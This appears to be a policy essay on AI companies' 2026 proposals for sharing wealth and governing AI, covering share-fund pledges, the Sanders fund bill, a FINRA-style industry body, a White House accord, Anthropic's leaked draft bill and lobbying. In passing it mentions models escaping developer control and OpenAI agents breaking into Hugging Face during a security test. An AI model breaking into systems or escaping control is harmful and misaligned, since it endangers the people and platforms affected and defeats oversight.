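The plans are hard to compare as percentages, so suppose that each fund pays out 5 per cent of its value a year, the rate in the Sanders bill, and that 340 million Americans share the payout equally. The latest sale of Anthropic's shares, on 28 May 2026, valued the company at $965 billion (Forge, *Anthropic stock*). Sanders estimates that his fund would be worth around $7 trillion (Newsday, 2026), which implies that the companies it covers are worth around $14 trillion in total.

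If Altman's levy ran at the full rate throughout and the public kept its shares, each year's issue would leave the other owners with 97.5 per cent of their previous stake. After ten years they would own 77.6 per cent of the company and the public would own 22.4 per cent.

| | Value of the public's stake | Yearly payout | Per American |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of Anthropic at $965 billion | $48 billion | $2.4 billion | $7 |
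| 5% of Anthropic at $2 trillion | $100 billion | $5 billion | $15 |
| Ten years of the levy on Anthropic at $965 billion | $216 billion | $10.8 billion | $32 |
| 5% of all the companies in the Sanders bill | $700 billion | $35 billion | $103 |
| Ten years of the levy on the same companies | $3.1 trillion | $157 billion | $460 |
| The Sanders bill | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,030 |

These figures assume constant company values, and the payments would double if those values doubled. But for a 5 per cent stake in one company to pay every American $1,000 a year, that company would have to be worth $136 trillion, over two and a half times what Altman counted for all American companies in 2021. His $13,500 is so high because his plan would tax all large companies and all private land, and distribute each year's proceeds in full.

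A small fund could still matter if it went to fewer people. Anthropic has mentioned "specific populations" and workers who lose their jobs to AI. The $2.4 billion in the first row would give a million of them about $2,400 each. The choice of recipients is therefore the most important decision about the fund, and Anthropic has kept that decision for itself.

The Sanders figure has problems too. A payment of $1,030 would use the whole $350 billion, leaving nothing for the health care, education and housing that the bill is also supposed to fund. The cash is also uncertain, because the fund cannot sell shares and Sanders expects to pay for the appropriations out of company dividends. Private owners would hold the other half of the shares and receive the same dividends, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year, more than the roughly $630 billion that all S&P 500 companies together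 paid in 2024. Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms are not profitable yet.

Anthropic's fund has a similar difficulty on a smaller scale. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, expects donations to come from selling shares or perhaps from future dividends. The initial 5 per cent stake is worth more than the $41 billion that Anthropic raised in May, so the fund could not sell it quickly without lowering the share price.

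### Arguments about motive

Sceptics see the offers as a way to buy off a public that is turning against AI. *No "New Deal" for OpenAI*, a critical essay, treats OpenAI's paper as a response to bipartisan resistance to the industry. Residents in several states have fought new data centres over electricity and water, and students have booed graduation speakers who mentioned AI. CNN's *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (2026) reported that the talks came amid growing government scrutiny of AI firms.

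The timing of Altman's proposals counts against simple strategic accommodation but does not settle the question. He proposed a compulsory levy in 2021, when no such legislation threatened his company, and his talks with the White House began before Sanders published his plan. But his offer has since shrunk. At its full rate, the levy would have taken about 5 per cent of every large company every two years, whereas the stake he discussed in 2026 was a single donation of at most 5 per cent. The levy was also easier to propose in 2021, because companies much larger than OpenAI would have paid most of it. By 2026 OpenAI was one of the companies that would pay.

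Anthropic's timing drew more direct criticism. It had confidentially filed a draft registration for a share offering, and in October it was preparing to go public as soon as November. Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, reported the pledge alongside the coming sale and increasingly negative public reactions to AI. Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor and longtime critic of the industry, accused the company of trying to "curry public favor while still holding control". But the date has an innocent explanation. Ritter pointed out that investors need to know what they are buying, and that a company that gave away 5 per cent of its shares only after the sale would have misled them. This explains why Anthropic announced the pledge in October, but not why it chose a form that leaves the company in charge.

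Fortune noted that OpenAI published its paper on the same day that The New Yorker printed a long investigation questioning Altman's trustworthiness. The 13-page paper, which contains twenty proposals, must have taken more than a day to write, but OpenAI could choose when to release it.

Free-market critics worry less about motive than about how the plans would change the government. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) objects that plans like OpenAI's entangle business with the state and lead towards federally supported cartels. The American Action Forum, a centre-right policy group, argues that a government that owns shares in an industry's dominant firms will tend to protect them from newcomers. Stigler had the same concern about entry, but here the state would profit directly from the incumbents.

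A larger fund would create a larger conflict of interest, because the government would have a stronger incentive to go easy on AI companies. If a safety rule lowered the value of all the covered companies by 10 per cent, each American's yearly payment would fall from $103 to $93 under a 5 per cent stake, which few people would notice. Under the Sanders bill it would fall from $1,030 to about $930, and many would notice. But the Sanders fund's commissioners could use their votes to demand safety directly, while a 5 per cent stake would give the government almost no control over the companies.

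In 2021 Altman presented it as an advantage that citizens who own shares "want the share price to rise". He added that strong government leadership would have to balance that wish against other goods, such as the environment. Samuel Insull's companies had tried something similar in the 1920s, when they sold stock to customers partly to win their support against public ownership.

Another objection is that officials would be reluctant to let a company fail if voters owned part of it, so a government stake would act as a backstop. Sanders's ban on bailouts covers only the fund, so Congress could still rescue a company with other money. But the temptation to rescue AI companies already exists. The Congressional Research Service found that several technology companies associated with AI make up more than 40 per cent of the S&P 500's value, and warned that a sharp fall in their shares could spread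 through the financial system. A public fund that held mostly AI shares would also pay out least after such a crash, when people would most need the money.

Sanders answers that the public would have paid nothing for its shares and so could not lose money on them. His Senate office's release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, compares the plan to Alaska, where residents receive a yearly payment from a fund built on oil revenue. "When a public resource generates wealth, the public should share in that wealth", he argued. The principle fits Alaska because the state owned the oil. Applying it to AI requires explaining what the public owned, and the most plausible answer is the writing that companies used to train their models.

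Gardels, who defended the companies, argued in April that politicians had produced nothing better than OpenAI's paper and should turn its ideas into policy. His complaint was reasonable at the time, although public wealth funds already existed, and Sanders's office counts more than 100 of them worldwide. Two months later Sanders had written a bill with a tax rate, a payout rule and a governing board, none of which OpenAI's paper had specified for its fund. The companies may deserve some credit for drawing attention to the subject, and the summary of Sanders's bill cites Anthropic's page on economic policy.

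Company leaders have also endorsed compulsory measures. In June Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, the government might have to provide long-term income support. He suggested paying for a universal basic income with taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax. As of July, the Congressional Research Service had found no evidence of widespread AI-related disruption to the labour market. A company risks little by endorsing a tax that depends on something that has not happened, but legislators could quote the endorsement if the job losses came.

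### Does the New Deal comparison hold?

OpenAI's paper credits the Progressive Era and the New Deal with labour protections, safety standards, social safety nets and wider access to education. Altman made a similar comparison in 2021, writing that Roosevelt enacted a safety net that nobody would have thought possible five years earlier. *No "New Deal" for OpenAI* warns AI leaders to be careful with such metaphors. The main objection to the comparison is that workers, voters and elected officials won the New Deal over business opposition, so an industry that cites it as a model for its own proposals misreads how it happened.

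The critics' case is clearest on labour protections. Employers tried to weaken the right to organise in the Recovery Act and then fought the Wagner Act. OpenAI's ideas include "worker voice", which it describes as formal input into how employers use AI. The company unions of the 1930s also gave workers formal input, but employers controlled them, so Congress banned them in the Wagner Act of 1935 and gave workers the power to make an employer bargain.

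OpenAI's proposed 32-hour workweek pilots would require much less of employers than Hugo Black's thirty-hour bill, which the Senate passed in 1933 before the Roosevelt administration replaced it with industry codes.

Old-age pensions fit the critics' account less well. Most of organised business opposed the Social Security Act, but a few large employers publicly backed it. Employers had also supported workers' compensation laws before the First World War. The claim that reformers won every reform over business opposition is therefore too strong for the whole period that OpenAI cites, though it is about right for the longest-lasting parts of the New Deal.

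Some of this criticism does not apply to OpenAI's paper, which attributes the reforms to "proactive political choices" and new public institutions and does not claim that companies granted them. But the paper omits the conflict over the reforms, and also the part of the New Deal that business leaders did propose, the National Recovery Administration, whose codes reduced output and collapsed within two years.

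The companies' own pledges have a closer precedent in the years just before the New Deal. General Electric set up an unemployment fund with its workers in 1930, and other large firms offered pensions that they designed and could change. Anthropic's fund is similar because the company decides who benefits and how much. The Social Security Act created a compulsory tax and a public pension with rules that Congress wrote, and workers could count on it when they changed jobs. Altman's 2021 plan was much closer to the New Deal than anything AI companies offered in 2026, because it would have used a tax to pay every adult by law.

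The politics are different too. By 1933 about a quarter of American workers were unemployed, and Roosevelt had large majorities in Congress. Francis Townsend's pension plan never had the votes to pass, but it frightened legislators into supporting the administration's more modest bill. Sanders's 50 per cent proposal could put similar pressure on moderates in 2026. But the moderates of 1935 had a finished government bill to vote for, while in October 2026 the alternatives to Sanders's bill were company pledges and an unfinished negotiation between OpenAI and the White House.

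## AI companies' proposals for governing AI, 2023–2026

The offers of shares were mostly new in 2026, but AI companies had been offering to restrain themselves since 2023. On 21 July of that year, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to President Joe Biden's White House. They promised to test models for dangerous abilities before release, with outsiders taking part, and to report publicly on what their models could do. They also promised to guard their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. Eight more firms signed up in September, and Apple followed in 2024.

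No agency was responsible for checking whether the companies kept their promises. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and other outside researchers scored all 16 companies on what they had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over 50 per cent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero. A company that protected its weights well but did not disclose this would also have scored zero. Some secrecy about security is sensible, but the public cannot rely on promises that it has no way to check.

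In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee that a federal agency should license the most capable models and be able to withdraw the licence. Two years later he told another committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI.

### An industry body modelled on FINRA

In June 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each published a framework for federal AI law. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's framework specified preemption of state law far more fully than the methods for measuring risk or the institutions that would assess it. Policymakers would have to develop many of those methods and institutions themselves. Google proposed a self-regulatory organisation, which it called a FARO, like the securities dealers' body FINRA.

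In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published an essay calling for an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision, which he wanted running before the end of the year (Thomas 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*). Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, which the White House chief of staff was reviewing. Under that plan, the regulator would report to the SEC. Meta reportedly opposed the plan.

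Officials had their own reasons to want an institution. After Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company switch it off. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. The government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations, and Thomas thinks neither side considered this a workable way to regulate.

None of the proposals said much about how the body would run. Thomas filled in the details himself:

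1. Every developer that maintains a model trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations would have to join. Only a handful of current models are that large.
2. Technical staff would draft the rules, and a board with a majority of independent members would vote on them. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry.
3. A government agency would approve each rule. It could also demand a rule by a deadline and write its own if the response was inadequate.
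4. Models would have to pass safety tests before deployment, including models that a developer used only internally. A company could appeal to the board, then to the agency, then to a federal court.
5. A charge on companies that sell computing power would pay for it all.

The last item would probably cost little. An AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year, so a staff of 300 would cost about $300 million. If computing companies sold $300 billion of computing in a year, a charge of 0.1 per cent would cover that. Thomas prefers this charge to members' fees because it gives no single developer leverage over the budget. He prefers a private body partly because it could pay its staff far more than Congress lets civil servants earn.

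The third item addresses a weakness that the NASD had for decades. An industry body that has satisfied the law has no reason to write another rule, so Thomas wants members to know that the agency will act if they do not. He would also let the agency, not the members, change the size threshold, because incumbents would otherwise set it in their own favor.

He is more optimistic about enforcement. He expects members to want their rivals inspected, because each rule costs some companies more than others. That should work when one company breaks a rule at the others' expense, but not when all of them profit from a practice. Nasdaq dealers kept quiet about such a practice for years. The problem may be worse in AI because FINRA has thousands of member firms, while an AI body might have fewer than ten. Companies would elect their representatives on its board, but with so few voters, nearly every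 large developer could expect a seat.

Choosing a supervisor is also difficult. The SEC has the most experience with self-regulatory organisations, but it lacks the expertise and security clearances to judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. OpenAI and Thomas both point to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a group in the Commerce Department that already evaluates models. But Commerce has traditionally promoted industry, which could conflict with supervising it. Thomas answers that a President can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so any supervisor will follow the party in power.

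Making the rules binding would require an Act of Congress. Thomas suggests starting without one, by having the President use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to sponsor a voluntary agreement that would be exempt from antitrust law. The competitors would submit their testing guidelines to the Center for approval. This would be quick, but it would give them antitrust immunity before Congress had given anyone the power to change what they had agreed.

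### The White House accord, 29 September 2026

On 29 September six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on what he calls super intelligence. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the companies agreed to monitor their own frontier systems, bring in outside reviewers and make their directors responsible for oversight.

The accord created no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). This was deliberate. Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution"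 crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

Unlike the commitments of 2023, the accord covered boards. Under Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, shareholders can sue directors who ignore a risk central to the business. Such suits are hard to win, but a director who has publicly accepted responsibility for frontier safety will find it harder to claim ignorance. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against a company that deceives customers about its safety practices, but neither remedy stops a dangerous model before release.

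Some of the accord's terms resembled practices that a signatory's rival or partner might already follow. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) cites the accord as advocating steps similar to Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's. Amodei calls this process a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy a good practice because recruits and customers ask for it. This seems to happen with practices that are cheap or popular, but a company under commercial pressure can drop a voluntary practice as easily as it adopted it.

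### Anthropic's draft bill

While the companies were signing the accord, Anthropic was showing congressional offices a bill. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October. The bill is 37 pages long, is marked as last edited on 29 September, and never names Anthropic, according to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026). *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) relays that a spokesperson confirmed the bill was Anthropic's and said it represented the proposals in the company's June framework.

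The draft was plainly unfinished. The section for findings was empty, the penalties were blanks or figures in brackets, and there were three candidates for the title. But the central procedure was clear:

1. The rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A revenue test of $500 million would pick out the largest developers.
2. Each large developer would hire an outside evaluator, who would have to register with the Commerce Department and assess the company's models every 180 days. The company could pay the evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the results.
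3. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell Commerce.
4. Commerce could then ask a federal court in Washington to block the model. It would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
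5. The court could suspend the model for an initial 45 days.

Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that no other agency or official could suspend a model.

Under this timetable, the next evaluation could be almost six months away if a model became dangerous the day after an assessment, for instance because the developer had connected it to new tools. The draft would require developers to report dangerous incidents within days, but those reports would come only after something had gone wrong.

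### Clause by clause against the Obernolte–Trahan bill

Critics could compare the draft with a bipartisan one from the House. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill overriding state AI laws. He persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, according to LawAI, a legal research group. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had moved her to act. Their discussion draft, released in June, would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would have barred states for three years from "targeting the development of AI models", as Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported. They introduced the bill in July as the FRONTIER Act.

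Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, made the most detailed comparison, which the table follows.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Required, with standards and licences | Required, but evaluators certify themselves |
| Blocking a model | Easier | Commerce must prove its own case in court |
| State laws on frontier safety | Overridden | Overridden |
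| Child safety and other state laws | Kept | Kept |
| State courts' and legislatures' power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Kept | Removed |
| Developers' security, escaped models and automated AI research | Weaker | Stronger |

Anthropic's draft is therefore stronger on some points, including an important one, automated research. But the differences on evaluators and blocking affect whether anything in the bill would work.

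Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that, without licences, evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. This problem is common where companies choose and pay their own inspectors. An evaluator who charges more and reports the client to Commerce may lose the client to one who charges less and finds nothing. The ban on fees that depend on results does not remove this incentive, because the company can still hire someone else next time.

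A court deciding whether to block a model would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the evaluators. Commerce would therefore have to convince a judge on a technical matter from scratch, perhaps within days. The judge would also have to consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry" and noted that it did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

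A hypothetical example shows why the omission matters. Suppose a company has $50 billion in annual sales, two-fifths of them from the model in question. Suspending the model for 45 days would put about $2.5 billion of sales at risk, more than twice the damage that the draft counts as catastrophic. The actual loss would be smaller because some customers would switch to the company's older models, but a judge who read the instruction literally could still find that blocking the model would cost more than the harm it was meant to prevent.

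The critics also complained that the rules were too rigid. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, and the states could not do so in its place, so only a new Act of Congress could tighten the rules. Hashim called this indefensible from a company whose co-founder expected AI to be fully capable of improving itself as early as 2027.

Anthropic's June proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, had been firmer on the same points. It called for "qualified" evaluators and for governments and industry to set standards for them. It proposed letting the government block dangerous models, with penalties tied to a company's worldwide revenue. It also opposed overriding state law unless Congress passed something at least as strong as the framework, a condition that Anthropic's own draft did not meet.

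### Anthropic's replies

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied to the critics within days. Mowshowitz (2026) reprints the reply with objections in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino conceded most on state law. He said the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would rewrite it so that states kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut a model down. He also said some members of Congress were very reluctant to pass a bill that put no limits on state or federal regulation. Obernolte's long search for a Democrat who would accept preemption suggests that he, at least, was one of them.

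He defended the thresholds as a copy of California's but agreed that it was probably time to reconsider them. They look high after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test in the summer of 2026. The attack killed nobody, and $1 billion in damage would have been hard to prove, so under the draft Commerce could have acted only by persuading a judge that something much worse was imminent.

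Cimino argued that the power to block a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse. He said the court procedure would not replace export controls, which officials had used against Fable 5, and compared the procedure to emergency orders in workplace safety. Mowshowitz replied that under workplace safety law a court can issue a temporary order before the employer has been notified. He also thought the comparison understated the danger, because a loss of control over an AI system could be permanent. He wanted the government to be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards.

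Anthropic had good reason to fear arbitrary government power. Besides being subject to the Fable 5 controls, it was fighting the Pentagon in court over its blacklisting as a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Mowshowitz thought it was "more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than worried about whether the government could enforce rules on everyone. A prompt court hearing is a reasonable protection against a hostile official, but it does not require a judge to ignore expert findings or to weigh the harms on one side only. In 1906 the meatpackers' lawyers also asked for court review as a matter of fairness, and Theodore Roosevelt saw it as a way to prevent enforcement.

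On 30 November Amodei proposed five elements for a federal law: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to stop AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement, and a controlled pace at the frontier. The timing mattered because Democrats will take over both chambers of Congress in January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). The last two elements go well beyond the September draft. Cimino had said that such ideas were too new to turn into legislative language.

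A week later, on 7 December, Amodei addressed the leak himself. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that he had not read the text. He said some congressional offices had asked for wording that reflected Anthropic's approach, but his team had gone further and written a complete document, with preemption language that was too broad. He added that the company's position on regulation had not changed and that he would join the lobbying in person.

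His account is plausible, since a large company's lobbyists draft things that its chief executive never sees. But it is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's statement in October that the bill represented Anthropic's framework. If his account is true, congressional offices received a weaker version of Anthropic's views than the public could read, and the difference became known only through a leak.

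### What the companies did when laws were pending

In 2024, California's SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest AI models to write safety plans and made them accountable to the state for those plans. That July, Anthropic asked for changes, chiefly that the bill punish companies for catastrophes and drop most enforcement before any harm occurred. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a research institution, the amended bill removed a planned regulatory division and left enforcement to the attorney general, who could seek civil penalties only in limited circumstances, such as actual harm.

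Amodei then gave the California bill cautious support, writing that its burdens were "likely to be manageable". Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reported that OpenAI, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz still opposed it. Google also objected. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state laws. Later that year the industry's allies in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Amodei publicly opposed the moratorium, while Google, Meta and other companies reportedly lobbied for it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that the leading state bills then converged on transparency, partly because of the fight over SB 1047.

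Wiener's next bill, SB 53, required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. In September 2025 Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse it, according to KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies that met federal or European standards as meeting California's too. Newsom signed the bill three weeks after Anthropic endorsed it. Meta then called the law a positive step.

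Calvin, whose group Encode had campaigned for SB 53, said that a sheriff's deputy had brought an OpenAI subpoena to his home while the bill was pending. It covered, among other things, his private messages about the bill. OpenAI replied that it wanted to know who was funding Encode, which had supported Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Even if that was OpenAI's only reason, a small group had to deal with a wealthy company's lawyers while the legislature was still considering the bill.

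New York's RAISE Act followed the pattern of the meat inspection bill more closely. The legislature passed it in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. An Anthropic co-founder had complained that it was too broad. In December, after months of industry lobbying, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a version closer to California's law, with maximum fines of $1 million and $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed it and asked for a federal standard.

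Anthropic's conduct is therefore better than its rivals', though not by as much as its reputation suggests. It supported binding laws that others fought, but it first asked for weaker versions. SB 53 also required little change from Anthropic, which already published a safety framework and reports on its models. A company that supports a rule it already follows gives up nothing and makes competitors catch up, but the public benefits whenever a competitor was doing less.

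### Lobbying and political money

Federal disclosures show that the newer AI companies quickly increased their spending on lobbying. OpenAI spent $260,000 in 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic spent $280,000, $720,000 and about $3 million in the same years. The older companies spend far more, though on many subjects besides AI. In 2024, Meta reported $24.4 million and Google's parent company nearly $15 million.

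The larger sums now go to elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state AI laws, began in August 2025 with over $100 million in commitments from donors including Andreessen Horowitz. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave it $25 million of their own money that year. The committee's first target was Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the state assembly and was running for Congress. Meta committed about $65 million to committees of its own. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. The gift was more than six times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in 2025.

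Political spending shows effort but can overstate influence, because a donor who backs likely winners will seem more powerful than he is. In 2024, Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about other ways the industry might capture regulation. Fifteen named agenda-setting, 13 named advocacy and 10 named the industry's influence over academic research. These are the experts' opinions, so the study identifies channels of influence but doesn't measure how much influence the industry had through them. Agenda-setting does fit the events of 2026 well. The three June frameworks gave Washington its main options, and Google's became the starting point for a Treasury plan within about a month.

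### Who would pay for strict rules

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Anthropic's June proposals would bring new accusations that it wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, had already accused the company in 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In an exchange on X, Amodei said that critics in Silicon Valley oversimplify when they treat regulation, regulatory capture and concentrated power as the same thing, because many people outside the industry see regulation as a limit on corporate power.

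The companies answer the charge mainly with size thresholds. The June framework would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and also earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. Start-ups would be exempt mainly because of the financial tests. A common AI chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might use 40 per cent of that capacity. A run of 10²⁵ operations would take about 7 million chip-hours, or $14 million at $2 an hour. Plenty of start-ups can raise that much, so the compute threshold alone would not exempt them. Reaching California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would cost ten times as much.

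The September draft's definition of a frontier developer, by contrast, included anyone who had started to train such a model, whatever their revenue, so some of its duties might have applied to small firms.

Even with the money tests, compliance would take a larger share of revenue from the smaller companies still covered. If it costs $25 million a year, that is 5 per cent of revenue for a developer with $500 million and 0.05 per cent for one with $50 billion. New firms could still start and grow, but the burden would be heaviest on those just large enough to threaten the leaders. This would protect the leaders less than regulation protected Stigler's airlines, since nobody needs a licence to enter, and Congress could reduce the effect by phasing in the duties as revenue grows.

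Open-weight developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, so they cannot monitor users, withdraw a model or comply with a court order suspending it. A rule requiring any of these things would effectively ban open-weight releases of covered models, whatever the developer's size. Thomas would instead require companies that deploy open-weight models in America to use versions that had passed testing, with a public register of approved versions. Those companies would have no seat on the body that wrote the tests.

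The industry split over open-weight models in July 2026, when Nvidia organised an open letter defending them against possible federal limits. OpenAI and Google signed days late, after their absence became news. Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, did not sign. Masnick, who edits the technology site Techdirt, accused Anthropic of opposing a ban in name while trying to outlaw everything that made such models useful. Nvidia has an interest too, since it sells chips to whoever runs the models. But the rules Anthropic favours would burden it less than companies that compete by giving models away, whether or not that is why it favours them.

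The best defence of a rule against releasing model weights openly is that the danger may be real. A developer cannot recall released weights or repair a safeguard that a user has removed. If models can help people make biological weapons, the rule serves the public as well as helping closed developers. Evidence about who benefits therefore cannot show whether the danger justifies the rule. That requires measurements of what the models can do, made by people who do not profit from the result.

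Developers know the most about their own systems, and an agency that wrote tests without them would probably write bad ones. But outsiders can also learn a great deal about the risks if they have access. In October Anthropic gave six people from METR, an independent evaluator, access much like an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto them. Developers' expertise is a much stronger argument for compelling every developer to provide that kind of access than for letting developers choose their evaluators, draft the tests and decide which state laws survive.
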